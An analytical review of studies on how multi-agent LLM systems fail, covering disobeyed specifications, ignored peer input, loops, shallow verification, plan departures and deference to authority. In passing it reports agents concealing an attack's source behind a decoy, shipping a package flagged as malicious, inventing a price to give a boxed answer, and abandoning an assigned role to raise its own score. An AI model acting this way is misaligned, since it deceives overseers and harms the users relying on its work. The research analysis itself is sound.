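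A taxonomy from Salesforce comes closer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in which the agents represented different people or organisations. Its 20 failure modes include relying on a peer's claim without checking it, noticing a contradiction without acting on it, and "instruction over evidence". In one case of instruction over evidence, an agent with private instructions to cover up the source of an attack received proof of which machine the attacker had used and still reported a decoy. The paper matches this mode to MAST's "disobey task specification", in a reframed sense, so that category can include agents that obey a bad instruction as well as agents that ignore a good one.

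The same mode also includes a software release in which a security agent flagged a package as malicious and told the release agent to block it. The release agent shipped it anyway. This showed both excess deference to its own instructions and excess independence from its peer's warning, so counting it as only one of the two would require deciding which source mattered more.

Counts from studies of debate are similarly hard to interpret. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates between open models. Its label for refusing to revise an answer applies to five debates, and its label for sycophancy (agreeing in order to please) applies to one. Another label, which applies to 156 debates, covers both accepting weak reasoning and failing to use strong evidence. Those 156 debates could include refusals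 to revise or sycophancy, so the counts of five and one do not show which was more common.

### How much depends on the model?

Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with two open models, CodeLlama-7B and the larger and newer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The figures below are the number of runs, out of 100, in which each failure mode appeared.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
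|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored other agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Disobey role specification | 45 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Disobey task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |

All four modes became much rarer with the better model, though their shares of all labels may not show it. In MetaGPT, the number of runs with ignored input fell by 70%, from 40 to 12, but ignored input's share of all labels fell only from 6.9% to 5.6%, because most other failures became rarer too.

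The 1.9% share for ignored input may mostly describe CodeLlama, a small and outdated model. The 400 runs in the table contain 1,887 labels, of which 96 are for ignored input, and 82 of those 96 came from CodeLlama. The full dataset has another 1,242 runs. If those averaged 2.5 labels each, as the traces in the study's first version did, the whole dataset would have about 5,000 labels, and 1.9% of 5,000 is 95. On that estimate, nearly every label for ignored input came from these 400 runs, which would also explain why the share rose from 0.2% in April 2025 to 1.9% in October. The estimate holds only if the published shares include these 400 runs.

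Better models do not always lower the rate of ignored input, because an agent can only ignore input that it receives. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash did the work while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro gave occasional advice. The orchestrator included that advice in its next instruction to the working agent, so ignoring the advice came close to disregarding a coordinator. The paper reports ignored input at 17.3% across its experiments, compared with 1.9% in MAST.

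The share of failures caused mainly by ignored advice depended heavily on which component decided when to ask for it. On a set of software bugs, the share was 0% when the orchestrator decided, partly because it seldom asked. When a trained controller decided, the share was 58% of the remaining failures. Human annotators confirmed that the working agent had received relevant advice and had not acted on it. These shares count one main cause per failed run, whereas MAST's count every label, so the different counting methods may partly explain the gap between 17.3% and 1.9%.

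### Is disobedience a fault of the design?

Cemri and colleagues accept that agents can disobey a specification because the model is weak or the request is unclear, but they argue that a well-designed system should cope with both. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they changed ChatDev but not the model. They rewrote the agents' prompts so that only superiors could end a discussion, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a second version, the process could repeat until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied, and success reached 40.6%.

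Those percentages are 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The new prompts also told the tester to look for edge cases, so the three extra successes may have had nothing to do with authority. On a second benchmark, HumanEval, the new prompts raised success by less than one percentage point.

With the two open models, the choice of model affected the number of disobeyed task specifications more than the choice of framework did. ChatDev had 41 fewer cases with Qwen than with CodeLlama, and MetaGPT had 82 fewer. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT removed 23 cases with Qwen but added 18 with CodeLlama, so neither framework was better with both models.

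The framework seems to have mattered more with more capable models. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the two categories that contain all four modes. MetaGPT had 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results fit the researchers' view that design matters once a model is good enough, though the figures cover whole categories rather than disobedience alone.

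### Does disobedience predict failure?

If disobeying the task did serious harm, it should be more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues compared failed and successful runs for ChatDev and MetaGPT. They give only percentages, but these are consistent with 30 runs of each framework, and the counts in brackets assume that number.

| Runs with "disobey task specification" | Successful runs | Failed runs |
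|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 20.0% (2 of 10) | 25.0% (5 of 20) |
| MetaGPT | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 16.7% (3 of 18) |

In MetaGPT the label was twice as common in successes as in failures. The sample is far too small to suggest that disobedience helps, since two fewer labels among the successes would have made the rates equal. Across the frameworks, the label appeared in 6 of 22 successes and 8 of 38 failures, which gives no sign that it predicts failure.

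A program labeled as violating the user's requirements could still count as a success. The violation may have been trivial, the people who judged the finished programs may have overlooked it, or o1, the model that assigned the label, may have been wrong. If the violation was harmless, the run contains disregard but no excess independence.

None of the 60 runs contains ignored input or a disobeyed role, so the comparison provides no evidence on whether disregarding another agent makes a run more likely to fail.

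## Why do agents repeat steps and checks, and is that disobedience?

Five of MAST's 14 failure modes concern when a system stops and how well it checks its work. Together they make up 51.6% of the labels. In two of them, step repetition (15.7%) and not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), the system goes on too long. In the other three, premature termination (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) and incorrect verification (9.1%), it stops or approves work too soon.

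In the published examples of these failures, the agents often did roughly what the workflow asked of them, but the workflow had no good way to end or no check that could catch the mistake. An agent could also cause any of these failures by ignoring an order to stop or to check, but the examples rarely look like that.

### Repeating without an order to stop

In the first of HyperAgent's two Matplotlib cases, the orchestrating Planner wrote the same paragraph about the likely cause of the bug twice, word for word. Its Navigator also announced the same search twice. The agents had failed to reproduce the bug and drifted into unrelated steps, looking for something to edit. The published part of the trace contains no instruction to move on that they could have disregarded.

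Lost context can also make an agent return to a problem it has already dealt with. On another bug, HyperAgent's Executor found that a test script needed LightGBM, a library missing from the computer, and rewrote the script to do without it. It then told the Planner that LightGBM still had to be installed, as if it had never rewritten the script. Cemri and colleagues label this as loss of conversation history, which a stricter instruction would not have restored.

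Repetition is also a poor sign of failure, as Sebin and colleagues found on ITBench. In the 60 ChatDev and MetaGPT runs with known outcomes, it appeared at nearly equal rates in successes (about 4 of 22) and failures (about 8 of 38). Agents failed to recognise when to stop in 4 of the failures and none of the successes, and Cemri and colleagues count this among the more "fatal" failure modes. But four runs picked at random from the 60 would all be failures about 15% of the time.

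### A coordinator that only says "Continue"

AG2's mathematics system pairs a language-model assistant with a proxy, a script that coordinates the work. The proxy poses the problem, runs any code the assistant writes and otherwise sends a fixed reply. It stops when the assistant puts an answer in a box, the usual notation for a final answer.

One problem, about Monica making gift bows from ribbon, left out how much ribbon she had and how much each bow needed. The assistant correctly answered that nobody could solve it without more information. The proxy replied, "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query." The assistant explained again that it lacked information, and the proxy sent the same reply. The assistant then apologised and said that it really needed more information, and the proxy again told it to continue.

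Cemri and colleagues label this run as unaware of stopping conditions, but the assistant knew it should stop. It obeyed by taking every turn it was given, and declined only to invent an answer. The instruction was wrong, and the assistant was right to depart from it. The failure was the coordinator's, because it had no way to process its subagent's reports. Since the coordinator is a scripted proxy, this was a design failure and not a decision to ignore the subagent.

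Another AG2 run suggests that a more obedient assistant would have done worse. In the problem, Scarlett buys an aquarium, rocks, coral, fish food and 20 fish, but the problem gives no price for the fish. The assistant treated the number of fish as their price in dollars and put $43 in the box. The proxy, which had kept a correct answer in a loop, accepted this one despite the made-up price because a boxed answer satisfied the stopping rule.

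The fixed reply can also be useful, since an assistant in the middle of a calculation needs another turn. In a third run, the assistant had to find a forgotten quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine, the proxy told it to continue, and it finished with a score of 130. The right answer is 60, and none of the known scores was above 100. The proxy accepted the result without checking it, so the same simple rule produced both too much persistence and too little verification.

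Cemri and colleagues later revised the prompt to tell the assistant to put "None" in the box when a problem lacked data, and to verify its solution step by step. Accuracy with GPT-4 rose from 84.75% to 89.75% on 200 problems, but the two instructions were tested together, so their effects can't be separated.

### The same model in two workflows

The 400 runs with open models also allow a comparison of two workflows that use the same model. The table again counts runs out of 100.

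| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

With Qwen, agents failed to recognise the end of the task in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs. Since both systems used the same model, the frameworks must account for at least part of the gap.

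But MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev, and had about three times as many runs with missing or incorrect verification. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT similarly had 1.56 times as many failures as ChatDev in the category that covers premature stopping and poor verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev verifies better because it has separate review and testing phases. Those phases also give its agents more conversations to end.

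The comparison doesn't show which feature of the frameworks made the difference. ChatDev and MetaGPT have different prompts, roles and stages, and Cemri and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. A plausible cause is that ChatDev divides its work into many two-agent conversations, each of which the agents have to end themselves. If a run has *k* such conversations and the agents miss the end of each with probability *q*, independently of the others, then:

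share of runs with at least one missed ending = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each run has ten conversations and the agent has a 25% chance of missing each ending, 94% of runs will have at least one missed ending. Qwen could therefore have ended most of its ChatDev conversations properly and still have produced the figure in the table. The count measures how many runs had the problem, not how often an agent failed when it was time to stop.

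The workflow alone doesn't determine how often agents repeat steps, either. With CodeLlama, agents repeated steps in nearly every run in both frameworks. With GPT-4o, on a smaller set of similar tasks, ChatDev failed to recognise the end of the conversation in only about 2 of 30 runs and repeated steps in about 6. ChatDev seems to depend on a model that can tell when a conversation is over, and GPT-4o was apparently much better at this than Qwen.

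The labels are also uncertain, because no human annotated these 400 runs. If o1 mistook some of ChatDev's planned review rounds for needless repetition, its count would be too high.

Agents in a system with a coordinator can stop too early or repeat steps. AppWorld has a supervisor, and its runs often ended too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble telling when to stop because AppWorld has no predefined workflow. OpenManus, which is hierarchical, tended to repeat steps instead.

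### Checks that let bad work through

A system can check its work and still approve something unusable, as ChatDev did with a chess program. The code compiled and passed the review phases, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it contained errors that appeared only when someone ran it.

MetaGPT's chess program had its own tests, but the trace shows they were weak. Five published tests each put a piece on the board and check that the program accepts a particular move, such as a knight going from b1 to c3. None checks that the program refuses an illegal move, so a program that let any piece go anywhere would pass all five.

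The five tests also miss a mistake in the pawn code. White pawns advance up the board, but the program allows their two-square first move from the seventh row instead of the second. From there, the move would take the pawn off the board.

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers checked only whether the code compiled or contained leftover "to do" comments, although their prompts asked for thorough checks. These shallow checks fit the broad definition of disregard. They would count as excess independence if the verifiers could have tested the rules but skipped the work. If the model did not know how to write a better test, the problem was a lack of ability, and repeating the instruction would do little.

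A verifier might also approve bad work because it accepts the author's assurances. This is excess deference only if the verifier had evidence against the work, as when a reviewer sees a failed test but accepts the programmer's assurance that everything is fine. If the reviewer instead runs a poor test and approves the program because it passes, the problem is weak verification.

In one HyperAgent run, the Editor reported that it had successfully changed a function in Flask, a toolkit for building websites. The Executor, acting as verifier, then ran a test, which failed because the function did not recognise the new setting. The Executor trusted the test over the Editor's claim and concluded that the change had not been applied.

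Traces are often less clear than this, because a verifier may give no reason for its approval. Researchers could test whether the verifier is deferring by giving it the same work twice, with and without the author's assurance that it is correct. If the verifier finds the error only without the assurance, it was deferring. If it misses the error both times, it probably lacks the skill or information to find it.

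### When agents wait for each other

Newer models also get stuck. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with several multi-agent methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each method could use at most four agents, and subagents could not start other subagents. The researchers then examined the DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs that scored well below average and sorted the main failures into three types: misunderstanding the task, stopping too early, and local deadlock, in which agents depend on each other in a circle and the work stops.

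Deadlock was more common with multiple agents on programming tasks, where later steps rely heavily on earlier ones. Stopping too early was more common with single agents on research and everyday tasks, where a long record of earlier work made them lose track of what remained. The scores followed a similar pattern with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) |
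|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Three existing multi-agent methods | 67.5 to 71.5 | 52.7 to 65.9 |
| The researchers' own method | 75.5 | 71.8 |

These scores include every kind of failure, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of deadlock. Yuan and colleagues also do not report how reliably they sorted the failures.

Their worked example of a deadlock involves preparing the computer game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The simulator's memory layout determines which settings the build must use. The system assigned the build to one agent and validation to another, but it omitted the link that would have passed the memory layout to the build agent. The build agent kept changing unrelated settings, while the validation agent kept rebuilding and running the program, waiting for a version that worked.

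Each agent was doing its job, and each new attempt was a reasonable response to the last failure. The loop came from how the system divided the task, so this is another design failure. Telling either agent to follow its instructions more closely would have prolonged the loop. The build agent needed the memory layout before its first attempt.

### Discussions that never settle

Agents can also fail to finish because they follow instructions that conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three agents, each representing a different community, to plan a cultural festival. The agent for an East Asian community wanted a large performance at midday. The agent for a South Asian religious community required complete silence then and bare feet in sacred areas, while the agent for a modern Western community insisted on shoes for safety.

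The agents negotiated for ten rounds. After each round, a fourth agent summarised their positions, listed the conflicts and scored their progress towards agreement from 0 to 10. A run counted as a success if its score ever reached 8. In one condition the fourth agent only summarised, and in the other it also proposed compromises, such as moving the performance or laying flooring that would make bare feet safe. The researchers ran each condition three times.

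Without proposals, one run occasionally went above 8 in the last few rounds, and the other two stayed near 5. In one of the runs, the first agent moved its performance from noon to 11:00, but the agents still did not reach a stable agreement. With proposals, all three runs rose quickly in the first two or three rounds, then passed 8 and mostly stayed between 9 and 10.

The agents in the stalled runs were holding to the demands of the communities they represented. They were not disregarding a coordinator, because nobody had the job of settling their dispute. The fourth agent could not impose a solution in either condition, so its suggestions seem to have helped without added authority. However, it also scored the agreements that its suggestions had shaped, and no independent judge checked whether the final plans were workable.

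## How often do subagents depart from the plan, and what does it cost?

The most direct measurement comes from *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026), which compared an orchestrator's instructions with its subagents' actions in 2,650 runs of a system that manages energy use in buildings. The subagents followed the plan in 82.7% of runs. When they departed from it, accuracy was 26.2 percentage points lower, though the departures may not have caused that gap.

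### An orchestrator and 11 specialists

A building manager might ask how energy use and cost would change with a larger battery and more efficient cooling. The orchestrator splits the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 specialists, such as those for heating and cooling equipment or for running simulations. The specialists use 72 software tools to alter or run a simulated building. In the runs counted here, the orchestrator also specified which tools each specialist should call and with which settings.

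The researchers wrote 53 requests and decided in advance which specialists, tools, settings and order of steps each one needed. A run's accuracy is how well it matched those expectations. They ran each request with every pairing of five models as orchestrator and specialist, and with two ways of writing the plan, for a total of 2,650 runs (53 × 25 × 2). The models were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and four open models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. All five were small or dated by 2026, so the rates may not hold for current models.

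The specialists also had permission to depart from the plan, since they were prompted to judge whether the orchestrator's instructions were valid and correct any that needed adjustment. In the other 17.3% of runs, therefore, specialists changed a plan they had been asked to review, which is not disobedience in the ordinary sense.

### What the specialists changed

| Departure | Share of departures | Approximate runs | Accuracy compared with runs that followed the plan |
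|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a tool | 59.0% | 270 | 39.1 points lower |
| Changed settings | 20.3% | 93 | 9.9 points higher |
| Mixed changes | 17.2% | 79 | 30.3 points lower |
| Added a tool | 3.5% | 16 | 1.9 points higher (no clear effect) |

Jiang and colleagues infer from the many dropped tools that specialists found the plans too detailed. A simpler explanation may be that weak models lost tools while copying, since even a specialist that accepted its instructions had to repeat them in its reply.

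The researchers say the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion one because small models follow instructions strictly. Yet the smallest model followed the plan least often, in 77.9% of runs, compared with 87.9% for the 9-billion model. Copying errors would also reconcile that explanation with this result, since a small model could be trying to follow the plan and still leave parts of it out.

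Of the four kinds of departure, only changing the settings seems to have helped. The orchestrator had chosen the right tools but perhaps a wrong value, which the specialist corrected. The evidence is weak, because testing four kinds would produce at least one result this strong about 17% of the time even if none of them made any difference.

The scoring also treats dropped and added tools differently. Its measure of tool choice is:

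tool accuracy = expected tools that the specialists called / all expected tools

Suppose a request needs tools A and B, but the orchestrator tells a specialist to call A, B and C. The specialist scores 100% whether it calls all three or sensibly drops C, but 50% if it drops B. Dropping a tool can only lower this score and adding one can only raise it, so some of the contrast in the table comes from the scoring rule.

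Adherence also varied with relative size. Specialists smaller than their orchestrator followed the plan in 86.6% of runs, and adherence was about 8 percentage points lower when the specialist was the larger model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that capable specialists are more likely to override the orchestrator. But the largest model can never be the orchestrator in those pairs, so the larger specialists probably received worse plans and had more to correct. At every size difference, accuracy was lower when the specialist departed from the plan, by between 2.2 and 37.5 points. The gap was largest when the specialist was two sizes smaller than the orchestrator, which is consistent with a weak model damaging a good plan.

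### What perfect adherence would have gained

Runs that followed the plan had an average accuracy of 52.5%. Jiang and colleagues write that accuracy "dropped by 26.2%" in the others, which could mean percentage points or a proportion of 52.5%. Their other results settle the question:

| Reading | Accuracy of departing runs | Implied average of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2 percentage points | 26.3% | 48.0% |
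| 26.2% of 52.5% | 38.7% | 50.1% |

Accuracy averaged about 26% with one way of writing the plan and about 70% with the other. Each had the same number of runs, so the overall average was about 47.9%, which means the drop must be in percentage points.

If every specialist had followed its plan, and the affected runs had then gone as well as the others, average accuracy would have risen from 48.0% to 52.5%. That would have closed about 9% of the gap to full accuracy (about 5% on the other reading).

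Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the orchestrator. When gpt-4o-mini was the orchestrator, accuracy stayed high whichever model was the specialist, and could exceed 90%. Better specialists helped much less under a weak orchestrator, because they were often carrying out the wrong steps.

Subagents departed from the plan about equally often in simple and complex tasks. Runs with departures were less accurate than runs without them, by 30.1 points in the simplest tasks and 10.1 points in the most complex. The gap was smaller in complex tasks because those runs often failed even when subagents followed the plan.

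### Did the departures cause the loss?

The 9% estimate assumes that departing from the plan made those runs less accurate. A bad plan could instead cause both the departure and the failure. For example, if the orchestrator's plan calls for a tool the specialist doesn't have, the specialist has to depart from the plan, and the run would have failed either way.

The difference in accuracy between the two planning methods shows how large this effect could be. Accuracy was about 26% with the one-stage method, in which the orchestrator read the full description of every tool and wrote the whole plan at once. It rose to about 70% with the two-stage method, in which the orchestrator first chose the tools and then read the details of only those.

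Imagine that all 458 departures happened in one-stage runs and that none of them made any difference. The departing runs would then have an average accuracy of about 26%. The runs that followed the plan would consist of all 1,325 two-stage runs and the other 867 one-stage runs, and their average would be:

(1,325 × 69.5% + 867 × 26.3%) / 2,192 = 52.4%

These are almost exactly the published averages of 26.3% and 52.5%, even though the departures in this example did no harm at all.

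The real runs can't have divided that neatly. Runs with changed settings averaged about 62% accuracy, far above the one-stage average, and runs with a dropped tool averaged about 13%, well below it. But Jiang and colleagues don't report departures separately for each planning method, so the true loss of accuracy could be much lower than 9%. To measure it, they would need to run the same plans twice, once allowing subagents to change them and once not.

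### Single agents depart from plans too

An agent doesn't need a coordinator to stray from a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of an agent that repairs software on its own. Its standing prompt contained a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers scored how closely the agent complied:

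compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which combine into a compliance score of 0.63.

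In one version of the experiment, the researchers inserted the plan into the agent's context again every five steps. These were the average scores with reminders:

| Model | Compliance when it fixed the bug | Compliance when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, but all four fixed more bugs. Liu and colleagues think that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the context, and that a reminder keeps the agent from straying into, for example, unrelated directories. Since the other three models improved with little change in compliance, the reminders may also have helped in ways that the compliance score doesn't measure.

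GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the bug report already contained enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. This may be why compliance was no higher in its successful runs than in its failed ones, since a low score can mean that the model skipped only steps the task didn't need.

Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models from 2026 write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time. A program passed each run that contained every checkable step in the declared order, even if other actions came in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

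| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

One missed step is enough to fail this check, so these rates look far worse than the 82.7% in the building experiment. If an agent follows each step with probability *s*, independently of the others, it follows a whole plan of *n* steps with probability *s*^*n*. An agent that follows 85% of its steps would follow 44% of five-step plans in full, and 20% of ten-step plans.

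On the household tasks, the models fully followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Length explains only part of this decline, because an agent with an 85% chance of following each step would still have fully followed 32% to 38% of the longer plans. The longer plans may have been for harder tasks.

The check agreed only weakly with two human annotators on 100 household runs (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The annotators agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), so even a careful reader often can't tell whether an agent kept to its plan.

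Disregarding a plan is therefore not unique to multi-agent systems. These studies define adherence too differently to show whether subagents depart from an orchestrator's plan more often than single agents depart from their own.

People who delegate work to agents complain about the same behavior. Among the user reports collected for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 13.0% described an agent that violated an explicit instruction, and 11.5% described one that departed from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often agents follow instructions.

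### When the plan is the problem

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still fail because the plan doesn't solve the task. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the quality of a plan separately from how closely the agent follows it.

Liu and colleagues tested bad plans by deleting a phase from the standard one. An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan missing only the reproduction phase. They seem to have followed the incomplete plan and skipped a useful step that they often took without one. This resembles excess deference, although they had not been instructed to skip the tests. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less informative, because without the reproduction phase it produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases.

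The standard plan also sometimes kept models from fixing bugs. With no plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard one. Much of that was random variation between runs, but 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers allowed for it. In the cases they read, the model had followed the plan by writing a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the model then kept changing the patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the code correctly. The models may have seen some of these bugs in training, which would make the test less necessary than for a new bug.

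Oota and colleagues tried enforcing the plan with software that controlled the order of the work, rather than leaving the model to consult a plan in its context. The table shows the percentage of household tasks each model completed.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| Plan in the context, not enforced | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
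| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Subgoals handed to workers, enforced | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Several plans tried, best result chosen | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

Oota and colleagues highlight DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92%, but the method that reached 92% also gave the model several attempts at each task. Enforcing a fixed plan, which comes closest to testing adherence alone, added about 8 points for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. For two of the three models, keeping to a plan helped much less than organising the work differently.

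### Broken promises between coding partners

Agents can also break promises to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two coding agents each add a new feature to the same program, with no orchestrator. The agents worked on separate copies and could exchange messages, but neither could see the other's code. Software then merged the copies and tested both features.

Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

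The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned a cause to each:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its work, and the other acted as if that work did not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents failed to share plans, answer questions or report their progress |

One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the promise but was not too deferential, because it could not see the code and had no evidence against the claim.

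The expectation failures most closely resemble MAST's "ignored other agent's input". In one, an agent's partner told it exactly where a piece of code would be inserted, but the agent worked as if that code would not be there. The partner's message was accurate and useful, so ignoring it was excess independence.

The 42% is much higher than MAST's 1.9%, but it comes from tasks designed to make the two agents' work overlap, and each failure has only one cause. It is also based on 21 runs, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 29% to 56%.

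Following every message might not have prevented many of these failures. When the researchers switched off messaging, the success rate did not change significantly. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that did not. But to avoid a conflict, agents only have to agree on who edits which lines. In one failed run, the two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

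Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may contribute to the expectation failures by teaching models to be wary of claims they can't verify. Such wariness is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work the model can't see. In the successful runs, agents tended to make specific commitments, such as exact line ranges, that left little to interpret.

### Do newer models work together better?

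Results from later in 2026 are mixed, and they measure teamwork in general rather than broken promises. In *MECoBench*, which tests agents in simulated physical environments, most models did better with a second agent than alone, but the open InternVL3.5 models did clearly worse. Pairing agents therefore does not always lower performance as it did in CooperBench, though the two benchmarks' tasks are too different to credit the improvement to newer models.

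*CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks that involve conflicts between agents. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5% of all tasks and 11.4% of the hardest ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20.8% and 8.6%. These models are much stronger than those in CooperBench and still failed most of the tasks, but the pass rates don't separate failures of cooperation from other failures.

A newer model can coordinate less often than an older one. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) measured how often agents with a shared memory coordinated without being told to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 valid trials and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40 of its trials, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50. A repeat of the experiment found a similar split between the two Claude models. Their effort settings differed in the original experiment, which may account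 for some of the difference.

### Leaving a role for a better score

Incentives can lead an agent to leave its assigned role. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a picker moved items from the shelves to a holding area and a packer shipped them. Each agent gained 10 points for every operation it completed and lost 0.1 for every second it was idle. The packer was faster than the picker, so it kept running out of work and losing points.

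With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking items itself in 9 of 10 runs, from the beginning in four and from the second task in the other five. With gpt-4o-mini, the packer kept to its role in all 10 runs, and in one of them its score fell as low as −18.8 while it waited.

The packer's only role instruction was its name. Each agent's prompt gave it one explicit goal, to maximise its own score. The prompt contained no instruction for an agent to stay in its role, and no coordinator gave one. The simulation also allowed either agent to do either job. A packer that picked items was therefore pursuing its explicit goal over an implied division of labor.

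Huang and colleagues attribute the switch to the idle penalty and suggest that more capable models adapt their roles more readily. But they did not run the warehouse without the penalty, and two models from different companies differ in more than capability. They also did not measure how many items the warehouse shipped. Only one agent could pick at a time, so the packer may have sped up the work while the picker was free, or just taken the picker's place and points.

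## How often do agents follow others when they should not?

When researchers deliberately give agents a wrong answer, plan or instruction, the share of agents that follow it ranges from none to all. The rate depends on the model and details as small as one sentence in a prompt. MAST has no label for this fault, so the evidence comes from experiments rather than counts of failed runs.

### A wrong plan from a senior doctor

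Huang and colleagues had five agents work in sequence to choose a patient's treatment. The first added risk scores to the patient's record. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan, A. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases, who discounted "paper data" and recommended a worse plan, B. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar dangers, and the fifth issued the final plan.

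The researchers ran the line ten times with each of two versions of the last two agents' prompts. One version did not mention the doctor's standing. The other described the doctor as highly experienced but included a note that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was A in all ten runs without the description and B in all ten runs with it.

This is excess deference, because the last two agents were able to reach the right plan. They always did so when nobody had praised the doctor, even though the doctor gave the same bad advice. Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, which is a little too strong for ten runs. If the true error rate were 75%, ten errors in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

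The praise came from the system's designers, and agents have good reason to take a designer's hint about whom to trust. The fourth agent was also told to stick to procedural checks, so it had little authority to reject a plan on clinical grounds. A designer who wants an independent check should probably leave out the praise and let the checker compare the plans.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested the effect of status labels alone. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated how positive a film review was. One copy had the label "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee". Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior did so in 24%.

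The labels had a different effect when Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model deferred in over 70% of trials whichever label it had. The stronger model deferred in 37% of trials as the senior and about 75% as the junior. Barkett concludes that differences in capability matter more than status. But the comparison involved only two models, so the result could also mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo readily revises its ratings with any partner.

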